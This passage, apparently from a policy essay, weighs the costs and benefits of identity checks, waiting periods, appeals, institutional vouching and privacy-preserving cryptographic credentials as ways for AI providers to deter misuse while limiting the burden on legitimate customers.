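The result changes if the provider drops the wait and checks identities only when someone makes a request that could cause serious harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 customers ever make such a request. Each check costs $12, with $2 for the fee, in line with Wybitul's estimate, and $10 for the customer's time, so the checks cost $24,000. If they wrongly reject 10.5% of these customers, as the best product did in the American study, 210 people lose access. At $200 each, their loss is $42,000, which brings the total to $66,000.

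If the check stops 10% of the determined misusers, it prevents an expected $500,000 of harm. It would need to stop only 1.3% of them to break even. Giving everyone the same check would cost $3.3 million and would prevent only $95,000 more even if it stopped every casual misuser.

| Measure | Cost | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day wait for everyone | $350,000 | $107,000 |
| Identity check for everyone | $3.3 million | At most $595,000 |
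| Identity check for dangerous requests only | $66,000 | $500,000 |
| The same, if each wrongful rejection costs $5,000 | $1.07 million | $500,000 |
| The same, with appeals that fix 90% of wrongful rejections | $140,000 | $500,000 |

The fourth row matters because a targeted check mainly affects virologists and security researchers, who may need the restricted answers for their work. If each rejected user loses $5,000 rather than $200, the check costs more than twice what it saves. Letting rejected users appeal, at $50 per case, makes the check worthwhile again.

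The targeted check also depends on software that recognises dangerous requests. If half the determined misusers successfully disguised their requests, the benefit would fall to $250,000. The check would do nothing about spammers, who rarely need a restricted answer. Low starting limits work better against spammers, provided most honest newcomers can work within those limits.

### Ways to reduce the burden

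A wait disrupts customers much less if they can do most of their work in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, grants a lower level of security access during a longer review. For ordinary API accounts, a provider could set the starting limits high enough for most new customers and delay only the rest.

A provider could also let customers choose between waiting and passing a check. The average loss is 50 cents a day, but losses probably vary widely between accounts. If 1% of accounts lose $40 a day and the others lose ten cents, those 1,000 busy accounts account for about $280,000 of the $350,000 weekly cost. Letting them verify their identity or leave a deposit instead of waiting would remove most of that cost. But misusers would also choose the easier option, so a weak check would let them avoid the wait.

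Institutions can vouch for people they already know. Once Anthropic has approved an organisation, administrators can add eligible colleagues without a new application. Freelancers have no employer to vouch for them, but a bug bounty platform or an open-source foundation may know their work well. An AI provider could accept recommendations from such an institution, and stop accepting them if the people recommended misused their access. The institution would then have a reason to be careful, but it might also hesitate to recommend newcomers.

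A useful appeal for people who fail a check would let a human reviewer look at the case and accept a different document. The provider could safely explain that a photo was blurry or a name didn't match. It would have more reason not to reveal how it spotted a suspected forgery, since a forger could use the explanation to do better next time.

An identity check can be a form of appeal. According to SC Media, an Anthropic spokesperson said the ID requirement in the company's July privacy policy was for a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned. For a wrongly flagged user, showing a passport may be better than losing the account, as long as the company considers the evidence fairly.

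Cryptography could let customers prove one fact about themselves without revealing who they are. For example, a university would check a researcher's documents once and put a signed digital credential on their phone. When an AI provider asked whether the researcher worked in an approved laboratory, the phone would use the credential to send a mathematical proof that they did, without giving their name. The provider could verify the proof using the university's public key.

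Bans could still work under this system. The phone would compute a code from a secret in the credential and the provider's name. The same person would always have the same code at OpenAI, so a banned user could not return with that credential. That person would have a different code at Anthropic, which would stop the two companies from matching their records. The code is close to Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier, and owners could sell it just as easily. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to accept digital credentials, and for now both refuse even a digital driving licence.
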